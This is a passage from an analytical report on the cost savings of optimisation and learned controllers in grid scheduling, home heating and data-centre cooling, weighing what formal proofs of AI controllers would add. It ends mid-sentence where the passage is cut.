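Once the operator has decided which stations will run, dispatch sets how much each one produces. This problem is much easier because no whole-number decisions remain. According to INFORMS's *MISO Applies Operations Research to Energy and Ancillary Services Markets*, MISO, the operator for much of the American Midwest, sends power stations new instructions every five minutes.

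Reserve is the spare capacity R in the table. It covers forecast errors and breakdowns, so it is a safety margin in the sense used above. Suppose the running stations in the one-hour example must have 100 MW spare. A and C can produce 500 MW between them, which leaves only 50 MW spare. The operator has to start B instead of C, and the hour costs £1,000 more even if demand matches the forecast exactly.

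### What operators saved by adopting MIP

Before MIP solvers were fast enough, most operators used Lagrangian relaxation, which removes the demand constraint and sets a price for power in each hour. The software works out the most profitable schedule for each station at those prices, then raises the price in hours with too little power and lowers it in hours with too much. But station B produces either nothing or at least 100 MW, so its supply jumps as the price rises, and total output may not equal demand at any price. The slides *Solving the economic power dispatch and related problems* describe the resulting schedules as usually infeasible, so operators had to repair them with rules of thumb.

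PJM, whose grid covers much of the mid-Atlantic region and parts of the Midwest, was the first large US operator to change. Eldridge and O'Neill (2018), in *Revisiting MIP Gaps and Pricing in RTO-scale Unit Commitment*, cite an estimate that the switch saved it $90 million a year in production costs. Mexico's operator made the same change and attributed savings of $2.2 million a year to it in 2013 and 2014, according to *Power System Operator in Mexico Reveals Millions in Savings*. Its new tool also modelled the power stations better, so the change of algorithm may not account for all of the savings.

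Estimates for the whole country vary widely. The slides on economic dispatch put the savings from MIP at more than $500 million a year in 2011 and more than $1 billion in 2015. Knueven and colleagues cite a figure of $5 billion a year from Richard O'Neill, an economist at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the national regulator. If each of the seven regional market operators in the United States had saved as much as PJM, the total would have been $630 million. The $5 billion probably includes benefits beyond those of changing the algorithm, such as those from the more detailed models that MIP allowed.

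MISO's figures are the most famous, but they have a different baseline. *MISO Unlocks Billions in Savings Through the Application of Operations Research* (Carlson, Chen and colleagues, 2012) reports savings of $2.1–3.0 billion from 2007 to 2010 and forecasts another $6.1–8.1 billion by 2020. INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, traces the estimate to MISO's own annual study of its value to the region. Before MISO ran a market, each utility tended to favour its own power stations even when a neighbour could generate more cheaply. Potomac Economics' *2010 State of the Market Presentation* likewise compares coordinated commitment with "the prior decentralized system". The savings therefore include the benefit of pooling many companies' power stations, and MISO could have achieved some of that benefit with the older algorithm.

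MISO's studies also include benefits that have little to do with scheduling. For 2011, MISO claimed $2.2 billion to $2.7 billion in benefits, less than a fifth of which ($426 million to $470 million) came from commitment and dispatch, according to Windpower Engineering's *MISO delivers billions in benefits to region*. The rest included better reliability and help with regulatory compliance.

The consultancy Brattle (2009) estimated the effect independently by statistically comparing power stations under different market designs. Production costs fell by 1.35% when a regional organisation first took charge and by a further 2.61% once it ran a full market, a saving of about $261 million a year for MISO at 2007 levels. These savings required neither machine learning nor a proof about a controller. The estimate is probably the best guide to what central scheduling was worth there, though it too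 combines the effects of pooling and optimisation.

### What a better optimiser could still save

The optimality gap limits how much any better schedule could improve on the solver's. *A Configuration Based Pumped Storage Hydro Model in MISO Day-Ahead Market* (2020) reports that MISO stops the solver after 1,200 seconds and accepts a schedule if the gap is below 1%. The test case had 1,085 generators and covered a 36-hour period that MISO had found hard to solve. Three versions of the model finished with gaps of 0.11%, 0.16% and 0.28%.

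Brattle's $261 million was almost 4% of production costs, so the total was about $6.6 billion. Gaps of 0.11% to 0.28% of that total are worth $7 million to $18 million a year. No optimiser of the same model could save more than that, whether it is a faster solver, a neural network or a verified AI controller. The real figure is probably lower, because the proven gap often overstates the true one. MISO's costs have changed since 2007, but to save $200 million on a total of $6.6 billion, a controller would have to cut costs by 3%, more than ten times the largest of these gaps.

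Small gaps matter to the owners of individual stations. Eldridge and O'Neill solved a 24-hour problem based on PJM with 24,264 on/off variables and compared 50 near-optimal schedules. Under the usual pricing rule, moving from the optimal schedule to one of the others shifted payments between consumers and generators by an average of 4.5% of the system's cost. An alternative pricing rule reduced the average to 0.19%, so the operator can fix most of this problem without a better optimiser.

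### Gains from a better model

A larger saving must come from something the present model leaves out or gets wrong. For example, combined-cycle plants contain gas and steam turbines that can run in several combinations, but a simple model treats each plant as one machine. Chen (2020) estimates the benefit to MISO of modelling those combinations at $34 million a year. This is almost twice the top of the range for closing the gap, and an ordinary MIP can include the extra detail.

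A learned method could also help with scheduling on a more accurate network model, because conventional software is too slow for this, though it is improving. Real grids carry alternating current, and the linear models used in scheduling mostly ignore the voltages in its equations. Operators therefore make a schedule with a linear model and then check it against the full equations. *Warm-Startable Progressive Integrality Outer-Inner Approximation for AC Unit Commitment with Conic Formulation* (2026) puts a closer approximation of those equations directly into the scheduling problem. On a test grid with 200 connection points, its method reached the target gap in 1,433 seconds, 58% less time than Gurobi, a leading commercial solver. That is still over MISO's limit of 1,200 seconds, and the largest real grids are perhaps a hundred times the size of the test grid.

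Better forecasts help every kind of scheduler. FERC's *Supplemental Notice of Technical Conference on Increasing Market and Planning Efficiency* (2026), the agenda for a July 2026 conference, describes a neural network that MISO and a national laboratory built to combine demand forecasts from several vendors. The network learns when each vendor's forecast tends to be wrong and adjusts the forecasts' weights hour by hour. On a limited period of past data, it reduced the average error by 14% compared with the best single vendor, and the error at peak hours by more than 40%. The existing MIP can use the new forecast, and reserve still covers the remaining errors, so the operator can benefit from the network without a proof about it.

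The hardest case for conventional scheduling is a grid with millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* argues that dispatching these devices centrally is infeasible because it would need too much computation and communication. According to PSAL Oxford, the International Energy Agency estimates that flexible devices could save $270 billion in network reinforcement worldwide by 2040. That estimate covers flexibility under any control method, so it has the same limitation as ARIA's figures.

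### What learning has added

Machine learning can make the existing solver faster. In work that FERC's agenda summarises, researchers at GE Vernova trained a model on thousands of solved scheduling problems to predict which constraints would not affect the answer, so that the solver could leave them out. In the best case, this cut solving time by 87%. If the resulting schedule also satisfies the omitted constraints, it is optimal for the full problem, because removing constraints can never raise the lowest possible cost. The software can check this and put back any constraint that the schedule breaks. A wrong prediction therefore only wastes time, so the operator has no reason to pay for a proof about the learned model.

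The size of a reported speed-up depends on the solver chosen for comparison. *Fast Relax-and-Round Unit Commitment with Sub-hourly Mechanical and Ramp Constraints* (2026), which uses no machine learning, presents a method thousands of times faster than an open-source mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver. But on a laptop, that solver could not solve problems with more than 270 generators, even without a transmission network. The grid operator MISO was solving problems with four times as many generators, and a network, in 20 minutes.

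In Britain, companies decide for themselves which stations to run, and the National Energy System Operator (NESO) adjusts their plans and secures reserve. Smith Institute's *Using explainable AI to reduce risk and improve efficiency* describes a learned model that recommends how much reserve to hold in each half-hour. The model uses weather, network flows and past forecast errors, and the control room can choose how much risk to accept. The institute, which developed the model, estimates that once in live use it could save over 300 MW of reserve in every half-hour.

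The baseline was a rule that NESO updates only when the clocks change. Because the rule ignores the weather, NESO will hold too much reserve on calm, predictable days or too little on windy ones. Ordinary statistics, such as a table of past errors by season, hour and wind forecast, could correct some of this. The institute doesn't compare its model with such a table, so the 300 MW combines the benefit of using daily data with the benefit of machine learning.

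Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, goes further by letting a learned system act on its own. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, the system forecasts the coming imbalance between generation and consumption, then activates the cheapest balancing energy. It uses a slower type first and keeps the fast automatic type for critical situations. Swissgrid says this reduces costs but gives no figure and mentions no formal proof.

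Control-room staff did not trust the first prototype and hardly used it. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* describes how Swissgrid won them over with open discussions, support from management and a group of interns who helped to run the tool. The tool became fully automatic between January and May 2025, and operators still check its results regularly. The published account is Swissgrid's own, but it shows that a national operator will hand over a narrow balancing task without a proof.

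SAGEflex deals with a harder control problem, because each device acts on local information without communicating. Its GradMAP system trained separate networks for 334 batteries, 333 heat pumps and 333 small generators on a simulated local grid. GradMAP's 12% saving, described above, was measured against a naive baseline. Its closest competitor, another learned method, achieved similar costs but took three to five times as long to train, so much of GradMAP's advance over other learning methods was in training speed.

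The results also give a rough estimate of the cost of keeping voltages closer to the network's limits. On one test day, Zhou and colleagues trained the devices with and without a penalty for breaking those limits. With the penalty, the largest breach fell from 3.6% of nominal voltage to just under 1%, and the day's cost rose 6%, from $4,452 to $4,724. Removing the remaining breaches would probably cost more, and proving that none could occur might add further cost.

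A central optimiser with perfect knowledge of the day would have given a lower bound on the cost. Computing this offline should be possible for 1,000 devices, at least with a simplified network. If the bound were 13% below the naive baseline, GradMAP would have achieved nearly all the possible savings. If it were 30% below, a better method, learned or not, could still save much more.

### The price of a guarantee

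An operator can already buy a guarantee without learning. Robust unit commitment replaces the single demand forecast with a range. The program chooses the slow stations first, on the assumption that demand will then take its most expensive value in the range and that dispatch will respond as cheaply as it can:

minimise, over commitments u, cost of u + maximum over demand d in the range of [lowest dispatch cost given u and d]

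*Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Security Constrained Unit Commitment Problem*, by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues (2013), developed this approach with New England's grid operator and tested it on the grid's data. It won second place for a research prize in 2015, according to ISO New England's *ISO-NE's research recognized internationally by INFORMS*. ESIG's *ISO New England develops innovative computer modeling application* describes a scheduling tool from the same operator that accounts for uncertainty, and promises "sizable savings" without giving an amount.

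In the three-station example, suppose demand for the hour could be anywhere from 430 to 495 MW. Either B or C can cover the whole range alongside A. At 495 MW, running C costs £31,900 and running B costs £29,750, so the robust program starts B. That choice costs £1,000 more than C if demand is 450 MW and saves £2,150 if it is 495 MW. If those were the only two possible outcomes, B would be cheaper on average when the probability of 495 MW was more than about a third. A robust schedule can therefore save money as well as reduce risk, but the operator pays a conservatism cost in a mild year. The guarantee no longer applies if demand goes above 495 MW.

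Proofs about learned controllers are also possible. Andreas Venzke and Spyros Chatzivasileiadis developed formal checks that use MIP to search for the worst behaviour of neural networks in power systems. Suppose A and C are running, and a very small network sets C's output to max(0, 0.97d − 386), where d is demand, while A supplies the rest. At a demand of 450 MW, A produces 399.5 MW, just under its 400 MW limit. The verifier represents the two cases of the max with a yes/no variable and searches every demand from 350 to 500 MW for A's highest output. It finds that A reaches 401 MW at a demand of 500 MW, which is 1 MW over the limit.

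Changing 386 to 385 lowers the worst case to exactly 400 MW, which proves that A stays within its limit throughout the range. But at 450 MW, C now produces 51.5 MW when 50 MW would be enough. The extra 1.5 MW of expensive power costs £105 an hour, £70 of which is due to the correction.

An ordinary dispatch program finds the 50 MW solution directly. A neural network that replaces it on the same model can run faster but cannot find a cheaper dispatch, and the proof only makes the faster network safe to use. The proof is therefore most useful where the solver is too slow, perhaps in scheduling with full alternating-current equations.

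The largest saving from a guarantee might come from holding less reserve. The Smith Institute gives no price for reserve, so this report assumes £10 per megawatt per hour, and £40 when prices are high. The higher figure fits the institute's remark that its model could save millions of pounds a week at such times, since £2 million a week for 300 MW is about £40 per megawatt per hour. At £10, holding one megawatt less all year saves £87,600.

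Suppose NESO adopts the model but at first releases only 200 of the 300 MW, because the model itself might be wrong. After a year of supervised use, engineers are willing to release another 70 MW. They will release the last 30 MW only if they have a proof.

| Reason for holding less reserve | MW released | Saving a year at £10 | Saving a year at £40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model, with caution | 200 | £17.5m | £70.1m |
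| A year's experience | 70 | £6.1m | £24.5m |
| Proof | 30 | £2.6m | £10.5m |

If the proof costs £2 million a year to produce and keep up to date, it adds a net £0.6 million at the lower price and £8.5 million at the higher one. If NESO could not use the learned model without a proof, verified AI would have to be compared with the best conventional rule. If that rule released 200 MW, verified AI would release 100 MW more, worth £8.8 million at the lower price and £35 million at the higher one, before the cost of the proof.

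The split between experience and proof is a guess, but the amount of reserve that a proof can release is limited. Most reserve covers sudden breakdowns and errors in wind and demand forecasts, and a proof about software makes neither less likely. A proof can release only the reserve that engineers hold in case the software is wrong. To save £200 million a year, it would have to release about 2,300 MW at the lower price or 570 MW at the higher one. Both are well above the 300 MW that the Smith Institute expects from its whole model.

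Conventional methods can also reduce the amount of reserve needed. GE Vernova's researchers tested a scheduler that plans for several possible forecasts and leaves decisions about fast-starting stations until later. On a test system, it needed less reserve than a scheduler that used a single forecast. New York's grid operator is developing rules that vary reserve with grid conditions, also without a learned controller.

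### Whether grids need proofs before AI runs them

Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, argues that verified AI controllers add to conventional methods of balancing the grid. Operators don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they keep extra fossil-fuel plants ready and waste renewable energy. He puts Britain's balancing costs at over £3 billion a year. AI could reduce this waste, but tests cover only a tiny fraction of possible situations, and fixing one failure can cause another. He concludes that the main obstacle is safety rather than capability, and that operators need mathematical guarantees before they trust AI with critical systems.

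The point about testing is sound. A controller with a 1% chance each year of causing a major blackout would have a 95% chance of running for five years without one. If a blackout costs £2 billion, that risk amounts to £20 million a year, which would cancel most of the £26 million saved by the full 300 MW at the lower price. A proof that removed the risk would be worth much more than the last 30 MW of reserve. As in the invented plant example, though, the proof's value cannot exceed the controller's advantage over the best alternative.

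But the argument is too strong as a description of what operators require, because Swissgrid's system runs without a published proof. In *The use of AI for improving energy security*, van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024) found that AI was already used in the electricity systems of the United States, the European Union, China and the UK. In their simulations, AI improved energy security on the customer's side of the meter, for example by shifting demand. They found no evidence that it helped on the grid's side, though they warn that their method may have missed such a benefit.

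The examples in this section suggest that operators accept learned software when something else limits the damage it can do. A solver can check a predicted list of constraints, reserve capacity covers forecast errors, and engineers can override a reserve recommendation. Swissgrid's system has the most freedom, but it only chooses among types of balancing energy, and staff watch the results.

A proof also needs a correct model, which is hard to get even for the standard scheduling problem. In *Operations Research Meets AI*, Tang (2026) reports that UnitCommitment.jl, an open-source package he was using to produce training data, rejected a valid schedule. He traced the bug to a typo in the published version of the paper by Knueven and colleagues. The error affected stations that may run for only one hour, whose output then has to respect both a start-up limit and a shut-down limit. The wrong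 constraint was too strict, so it could only have wasted money, but one that was too loose could have let a proof certify an unsafe schedule. Dalrymple wants operators to monitor continuously whether the model still matches reality. To cover blackouts that involve voltage, the model would also need the alternating-current equations that make scheduling so slow.

Dalrymple's argument is strongest for the devices in SAGEflex. The project's researchers say that the lack of safety guarantees has prevented operators from adopting this kind of learning. They offer no survey to support that, but it is plausible, because no central solver checks what a thousand independent devices do and no engineer could watch them all. With a proof that the devices together respect the voltage limits, operators might use devices they would otherwise leave idle. The main alternative would be a simple safety filter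 in each device, such as a rule that cuts a generator's output when the local voltage gets too high. GradMAP's tests did not include such a filter.

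## Heating buildings: model predictive control against reinforcement learning

A house is much easier to control than a grid. It warms and cools slowly, a simple model describes it fairly well, and a mistake usually just leaves the occupants chilly for an evening. Researchers can therefore run MPC and reinforcement learning (RL) in the same building and compare the results directly.

### A month each in an occupied house

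Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran each method for about a month in an occupied, detached 1920s house in Indiana. The house has a heat pump and backup electric resistance heaters. Once an hour the controller sent a new temperature setting to the thermostat, and the manufacturer's software ran the equipment. The occupants wanted 18 °C from midnight to 6 am and 20 °C the rest of the time.

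Both controllers planned 24 hours ahead with the same kind of model, in which the indoor air exchanges heat with the outdoors and with the heavy parts of the building. For MPC, a researcher fitted the model to past data and did not change it afterwards. The RL controller, Ibex-RL, first learned from past data to imitate the existing thermostat, then adjusted its model and its cost weights every night. Ibex-RL closely resembles MPC because it also solves a planning problem every hour, so the test provides little evidence about RL that works without a model.

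The MPC days fell in early 2023 and the RL days in early 2025. To correct for the weather, Mulayim and colleagues fitted a line to each controller's daily electricity use:

E = β(T − x₀)

Here T is the day's average outdoor temperature and x₀, about 9.8 °C, is the temperature at which heating stops. The baseline was the same heat pump run at a constant thermostat setting. Because x₀ is the same for every controller, the saving from MPC is 1 − β(MPC)/β(baseline) at any T below x₀. On a day that averages 0 °C, the lines give about 51 kWh for the baseline, 42 for MPC and 40.5 for RL.

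MPC saved 18.1% (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 30.9%) and RL saved 20.9% (2.6% to 38.4%). The interval for the difference runs from RL being 25 percentage points better to MPC being 20 points better. With 23 usable days for each controller, the test could not show which was better and could easily have missed a large difference.

Part of the saving came from keeping the house colder, which anyone can do by turning the thermostat down. The average indoor temperature was 19.9 °C under the baseline, 19.1 °C under MPC and 18.3 °C under RL. When Mulayim and colleagues repeated the calculation using the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature instead of T, the saving fell to 11.3% for MPC and 8.0% for RL. MPC now saved more than RL, reversing the earlier order, but the difference between them was again not statistically significant.

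The occupants noticed the cold under RL and reported discomfort three times, once on the second day and twice in mid-February. By a standard formula, 7.3% of people would be dissatisfied with the temperature under the baseline, 9.9% under MPC and 13.5% under RL, against a usual target of 10%. MPC had an advantage in meeting this target because every 12 hours it searched for the lowest comfort weight that would do so, whereas Ibex-RL's reward had a fixed comfort weight that the researchers had tuned by hand.

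### Comfort as a limit or as a cost

A controller can always save energy by letting the house get colder, so comparing two algorithms means little unless both treat comfort the same way. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that treatment matters.

Let ℓₖ be the energy used in step k, suitably scaled, and let cₖ be the number of degrees by which the temperature T falls outside the comfort range, from L to U:

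cₖ = max(0, Lₖ − Tₖ) + max(0, Tₖ − Uₖ)

A hard constraint allows no violation at all:

minimise the expected sum of ℓₖ, subject to cₖ = 0 at every step

A soft constraint puts a price on violations:

minimise the expected sum of ℓₖ + w·cₖ

The weight w determines how much energy the controller should use to avoid discomfort. A degree-hour is one degree too cold for one hour, and with the scaling in this study, the controller should use up to 4w kWh to avoid one. That limit is 8 kWh at the largest weight in the main comparison, 2. At the smallest, 0.02, it is only 0.08 kWh, and the optimal plan is not to heat.

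The test building comes from BOPTEST, a set of detailed building simulators with standard test cases and built-in baseline controllers. It is a 192 m² house in Brussels with a 15 kW heat pump, floor heating and no cooling. A family of five is at home at night and at weekends, when the comfort range is narrower. The controller sets the heat pump's compressor every 15 minutes.

Liebeskind and colleagues ran MPC and two standard RL algorithms, SAC and DDPG, on this house with the same weather and the same definitions of energy and comfort. They tested each algorithm with both the soft and the hard formulation of comfort. Earlier comparisons had used one formulation per method, so a difference between MPC and RL could have come from either the algorithm or the treatment of comfort. In this study, the soft controllers differ only in the algorithm and its information about the house, and comparing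 each algorithm's soft and hard versions shows the effect of the constraint.

These are averages over three two-week test periods, with energy in kWh per square metre:

| Algorithm | Energy, soft (w = 2) | Energy, hard | Degree-hours outside range, soft (w = 2) | Degree-hours outside range, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 2.16 | 2.30 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| SAC | 2.11 | 2.81 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| DDPG | 2.13 | 2.76 | 14.3 | 12.7 |

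With soft constraints, the algorithms' energy use differed by about 2%. Switching to hard constraints raised energy use by 7% for MPC, 30% for DDPG and 33% for SAC. Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that how the constraints are formulated and weighted affects energy use more than the choice of algorithm.

That is right for soft constraints, but the table shows that the algorithm matters a good deal when the constraints are hard. With hard constraints, the RL controllers used 20% to 22% more energy than MPC and had more degree-hours outside the comfort range. Even with soft constraints, they had about twice as many degree-hours outside the range as MPC.

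### The price of strictness

The 30% and 33% partly reflect how the RL algorithms were set up, as well as the extra energy needed to meet a hard limit. The algorithms enforced the limit with a weight that rises during training for as long as the expected violation is above zero. Some violation was unavoidable because a test could start with the house already too cold, so the weight rose to its cap of 100 in every run. A different cap would have given a different energy increase. For MPC, the researchers set the weight at 1,000, which is high enough to give exactly the same plan as a true hard limit whenever the limit can be met. The 7% is therefore the better estimate of the extra energy a hard limit requires.

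The large penalty for RL probably arises because the RL controllers had less information than MPC. MPC had a filter that estimated the temperatures of the walls and floor, and an exact forecast of the heat from people and appliances. The RL controllers had neither. Without an estimate of the heat stored in the floor, a controller has to run warmer, as a safety margin, to stay above a strict limit. SAC trained with a fixed weight of 100 got down to 3.8 degree-hours, slightly better than hard MPC, but used 35% more energy.

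Avoiding the last few degree-hours took the most energy. For weights between 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding one more degree-hour required 0.08 to 0.6 kWh for the whole house. Going from a weight of 2 to the hard limit required about 13 kWh per degree-hour avoided for MPC, 25 for SAC and 75 for DDPG. The DDPG figure is uncertain because DDPG's violations varied between training runs by more than the hard limit reduced them.

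Strict comfort limits also reduced the energy savings. BOPTEST's own controller, a conventional one that reacts to the current temperature, used 2.50 kWh per square metre. Soft MPC used 0.34 less and hard MPC used 0.20 less, so the hard limit reduced the saving by about two-fifths. The hard RL controllers used 11% to 13% more energy than BOPTEST's controller, though they kept the house much more comfortable. An operator who insists on strict comfort might therefore get no energy saving from a learned controller to offset the cost of a proof.

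### Why a hard constraint is not a proof

All the hard controllers broke the comfort limits, though sometimes no controller could have avoided it. For instance, the house has no cooling, so a controller can't bring the temperature down if it gets too warm. In those cases MPC makes the violation as small as it can and keeps running.

Even when the limits can be met, MPC applies the constraint only to the temperatures it predicts. The model of the Brussels house has five temperatures and was typically off by about 0.25 °C over two weeks of validation data. The cheapest plan often keeps the house exactly at the lower limit, so a small error can let the real temperature fall below it. The constraint in the RL version is weaker, because training limits the average violation over many simulated weeks rather than the violation at each step.

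A guarantee would have to allow for errors in the model and the forecasts. Robust MPC does this by tightening the temperature limits, and results from the Indiana house give a rough idea of how much extra energy that would take. Under MPC, the house used about 4.5 kWh more a day for each extra degree of difference between indoors and outdoors. The model's average error was about 0.4 °C, so a margin that covered the worst errors might well be a full degree. On a day at 0 °C, that margin would cancel nearly half of the roughly 9 kWh that MPC saved.

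The Indiana house also had a safety filter, a fixed rule that stopped either controller from setting the thermostat below 17 °C. The rule limits only the thermostat setting, so the house would still get cold if the heating broke down.

A proof would not have prevented two of the three complaints either, because the controller was meeting its specification. The occupants were cold on those days in February even though the thermostat setting and the house were both at 18 °C, the temperature they had said they preferred for that time.

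### Why comparisons disagree

Published comparisons disagree on which method is better, and Liebeskind and colleagues list several. On the same simulated Brussels house, MPC beat three RL algorithms. In a study of homes that shift their electricity use, RL's cost saving averaged 62% of MPC's. Over a simulated year, the RL algorithm SAC saved 7.1% of energy, while three kinds of MPC saved 7.2% to 8.4%. But RL beat a linear MPC on systems that combine several energy sources, when forecasts had realistic errors.

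The quality of the model and the forecasts explains much of this. MPC tends to win when researchers give it an accurate model and perfect forecasts, as they often do in simulations. In the survey by Reiter and colleagues, RL did better in some studies where MPC had a poor model, but those studies did not test robust MPC, which would have been the fair comparison.

Both methods can perform worse in field conditions. Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control*, built four copies of a home's electrical system, each with a battery, solar panels and a simulated car charger. Simple rules, a learned decision tree and MPC came within 0.6% of one another on cost. Errors in the data MPC relied on removed some of its advantage. RL cost 25.5% more, but it was still training, so the result reflects learning during operation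 more than what RL can eventually achieve.

Tuning can change the ranking too. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 RL studies of heating and cooling, which found 68 reward structures whose weights researchers had chosen by trial and error. In the Brussels house, most of the change in energy use came between weights of 0.05 and 0.4, so two teams that picked different weights in that range could reach opposite conclusions about the same two algorithms.

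The measured benefit of RL also depends on the baseline controller. *Reinforcement Learning for Building Control* compares RL with a conventional controller on two BOPTEST buildings, one of them the Brussels house. When RL chose temperature settings, it removed more than 99% of the discomfort but raised energy costs by about 5%. In the study by Liebeskind and colleagues, soft RL used about 15% less energy than the conventional controller. That controller had no advance information about when the comfort range would narrow, and about half of its violations came in the two hours after a change. A timer that started the heating earlier would have prevented some of them.

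Some reported savings may not exist, because heat can flow into the test area from rooms outside the experiment. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) reviewed 80 papers on field tests in commercial buildings. In 46 of them, the tests covered only part of a building, and none of those 46 papers explicitly accounted for heat from neighbouring rooms. In a simulated example, better control of one zone appeared to save $1.83 over five days, or 18%. But the rest of the building had to supply some of the missing heat at a cost of $1.21, so the real saving was $0.62, or 1.5% of the building's bill.

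The Indiana test avoids this problem because it covered a whole house, but it covered only one. Its confidence intervals describe variation between days, not between houses. The controllers also had different training data, comfort weights and winters, so the test can't isolate the effect of the algorithm. The Brussels study does this much better, but it used one building, one climate, exact forecasts and an MPC model fitted to the same simulator that tested it. Together, the studies make it plausible that well-tuned MPC and RL can save similar amounts of energy when comfort is a soft cost, but they can't support a general ranking. The 7% should not be applied to a factory or a grid, where the limits and disturbances are different.

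### The work of setting up each controller

If energy savings are similar, the better method may depend on how much labour each requires. The first MPC installation in Indiana took a doctoral student about 190 days. The student spent about 150 days on databases, sensors and software that later projects could reuse, and 40 on the house itself. Developing the RL controller took another 45 days, with the sensors and software already in place.

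Mulayim and colleagues estimate that the next house would take nine engineer-days with MPC and six with RL. Either method needs four days to install sensors and connect to the thermostat. MPC then needs five days of modelling and tuning, and RL needs two. These estimates are the researchers' own judgments and assume that data from the existing thermostat is already available. Reusing the MPC software could close the gap. When the team did this for cooling in the same house, the work took only two days, but the resulting model was too inaccurate to deliver the savings seen in winter.

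RL needed a different kind of maintenance. Failures in outside software or sensors interrupted it five times, for about seven days in all, and each repair took between half a day and two days. A lost command also does more harm to a controller that keeps learning, because if the log records a setting that the thermostat never received, the controller learns from a command that was never carried out.

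At American rates, one engineer-day can cost more than $1,000, as much as a typical home would save on energy over several years. The three days that RL saves are therefore worth more than any likely difference in energy use between the methods. But RL still takes six days, which is far too many, and an ordinary thermostat remains the cheapest choice for most households until somebody automates the installation.

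A much simpler controller might get most of the benefit. Dierking, Khabbazi and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives*, designed one that needs only two numbers about the house: how fast its temperature can change, and how long it holds heat or cold. They took the second from averages over more than 2,000 other homes. In a simulated summer week with electricity prices that varied by time of day, the controller saved $2.03 on a cooling bill of about $21. A controller with a perfect model and perfect forecasts saved $2.35. (At a flat price, the simple controller appeared to beat the perfect one, because it let the house get slightly too warm.)

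In that week, no controller that kept to the comfort limits could have saved more than about 30 cents compared with the simple one. Savings that small could never pay for a proof for a single house. A manufacturer could spread the cost of one proof over a million houses, but the proof would have to cover all their levels of insulation and sizes of heat pump. A wider range would require a larger safety margin in every house.

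## Data-centre cooling and chemical plants: learned controllers used without proofs

Google, Meta and several industrial companies have let learned controllers run working data-centre and chemical-plant equipment without formal verification. A proof costs too much for a single house, but these sites have far larger energy bills. Mistakes there also cost more, because overheated servers shut down and a badly run distillation column spoils its product. Operators would therefore have good reason to insist on a formal guarantee before using a learned controller.

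### Google's data centres

Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat. In a typical data centre, chillers and cooling towers produce cold water, and air-handling units use it to cool the air that flows past the servers. Operators or simple software choose the set-points, which are target temperatures and flows for lower-level controllers to maintain.

The first version of Google's learned system only made recommendations. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%*, describe neural networks trained on past sensor readings to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by that of its computing equipment. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could avoid recommending actions that would break the operating limits.

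Google switched the recommendations on and off at a live data centre, so the baseline was the same site under its usual control. The company reported a 40% cut in cooling energy. Its announcement shows one typical day and does not give the length of the test or any correction for weather.

The 40% saving applies only to cooling energy. Google reports a 15% reduction in PUE overhead, which is all the energy that doesn't reach the computers. If a site uses 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, it saves 1.8 units out of 112, or 1.6% of its electricity.

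Another Google team tried a more conventional method. Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, ran the air-handling units on a large server floor with MPC, using a model that the controller learned in a few hours. The floor had dozens of units, each with a fan and a water valve. Until then, each unit had its own PID controller, a simple feedback loop that reacts to how large an error is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. The learned model was linear:

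x[t] = A₁x[t−1] + … + A₅x[t−5] + B₁u[t−1] + … + B₅u[t−5] + C·d[t−1]

Here x contains the temperatures and air pressures, u contains the fan speeds and valve openings, and d contains the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water, which the controller cannot change. Each step lasts 30 seconds. To estimate A, B and C, the software varied every fan speed and valve opening at random for three hours, within a range that past operation had shown to be safe. It then planned at every step, as in ordinary MPC. A model fitted to a week of the PID controllers' data did worse, despite having 56 times as much data, because those controllers had hardly varied their settings.

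With the same targets as the PID controllers, MPC cost 94% as much to run. A second version directly controlled the temperature of the air reaching the servers and could let it run slightly warmer, which reduced the cost to 90.7% of PID's. About two-thirds of the saving came from planning better for the same targets. The rest came from a smaller safety margin, which Lazic and colleagues achieved without a proof. They compared a day of each version with a week of PID control, so 9% is only a rough estimate of the saving over a year.

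Coordinating fans can save power because a fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed. If one fan runs at full speed and its neighbour at 60%, running both at 80% instead moves about the same amount of air with 16% less power (2 × 0.8³ = 1.02, compared with 1 + 0.6³ = 1.22). Optimisation can find this improvement without a neural network.

The operators who had been following the neural networks' recommendations found that carrying them out took too much effort, so they asked for an automatic version. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting system. Every five minutes, it reads thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions and sends the best permitted ones to the data centre. Over nine months, its average energy saving rose from 12% to about 30%. The saving was measured against the energy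 used per unit of cooling before AI control, so the 30% may include other improvements that staff made in the meantime.

Google deliberately kept the controller within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, and accepted a smaller energy saving as a result. This conservatism did not give Google a formal guarantee. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the range as the technology matured.

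*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed RL, because no public primary source shows that it was RL rather than predictive control. Software that predicts the effects of many actions and picks the best permitted one works much like MPC with a learned model, so not all of the 30% can be credited to learning.

### Trials at two commercial sites

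In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) adapted Google's method to a university campus and to a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They worked with Trane, which supplies building management systems.

Every five minutes, their controller generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as chiller temperatures and the number of pumps running. For each combination, ten neural networks predict the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the most extreme value of every reading that has a limit. When the limit is a maximum, the controller keeps a combination only if

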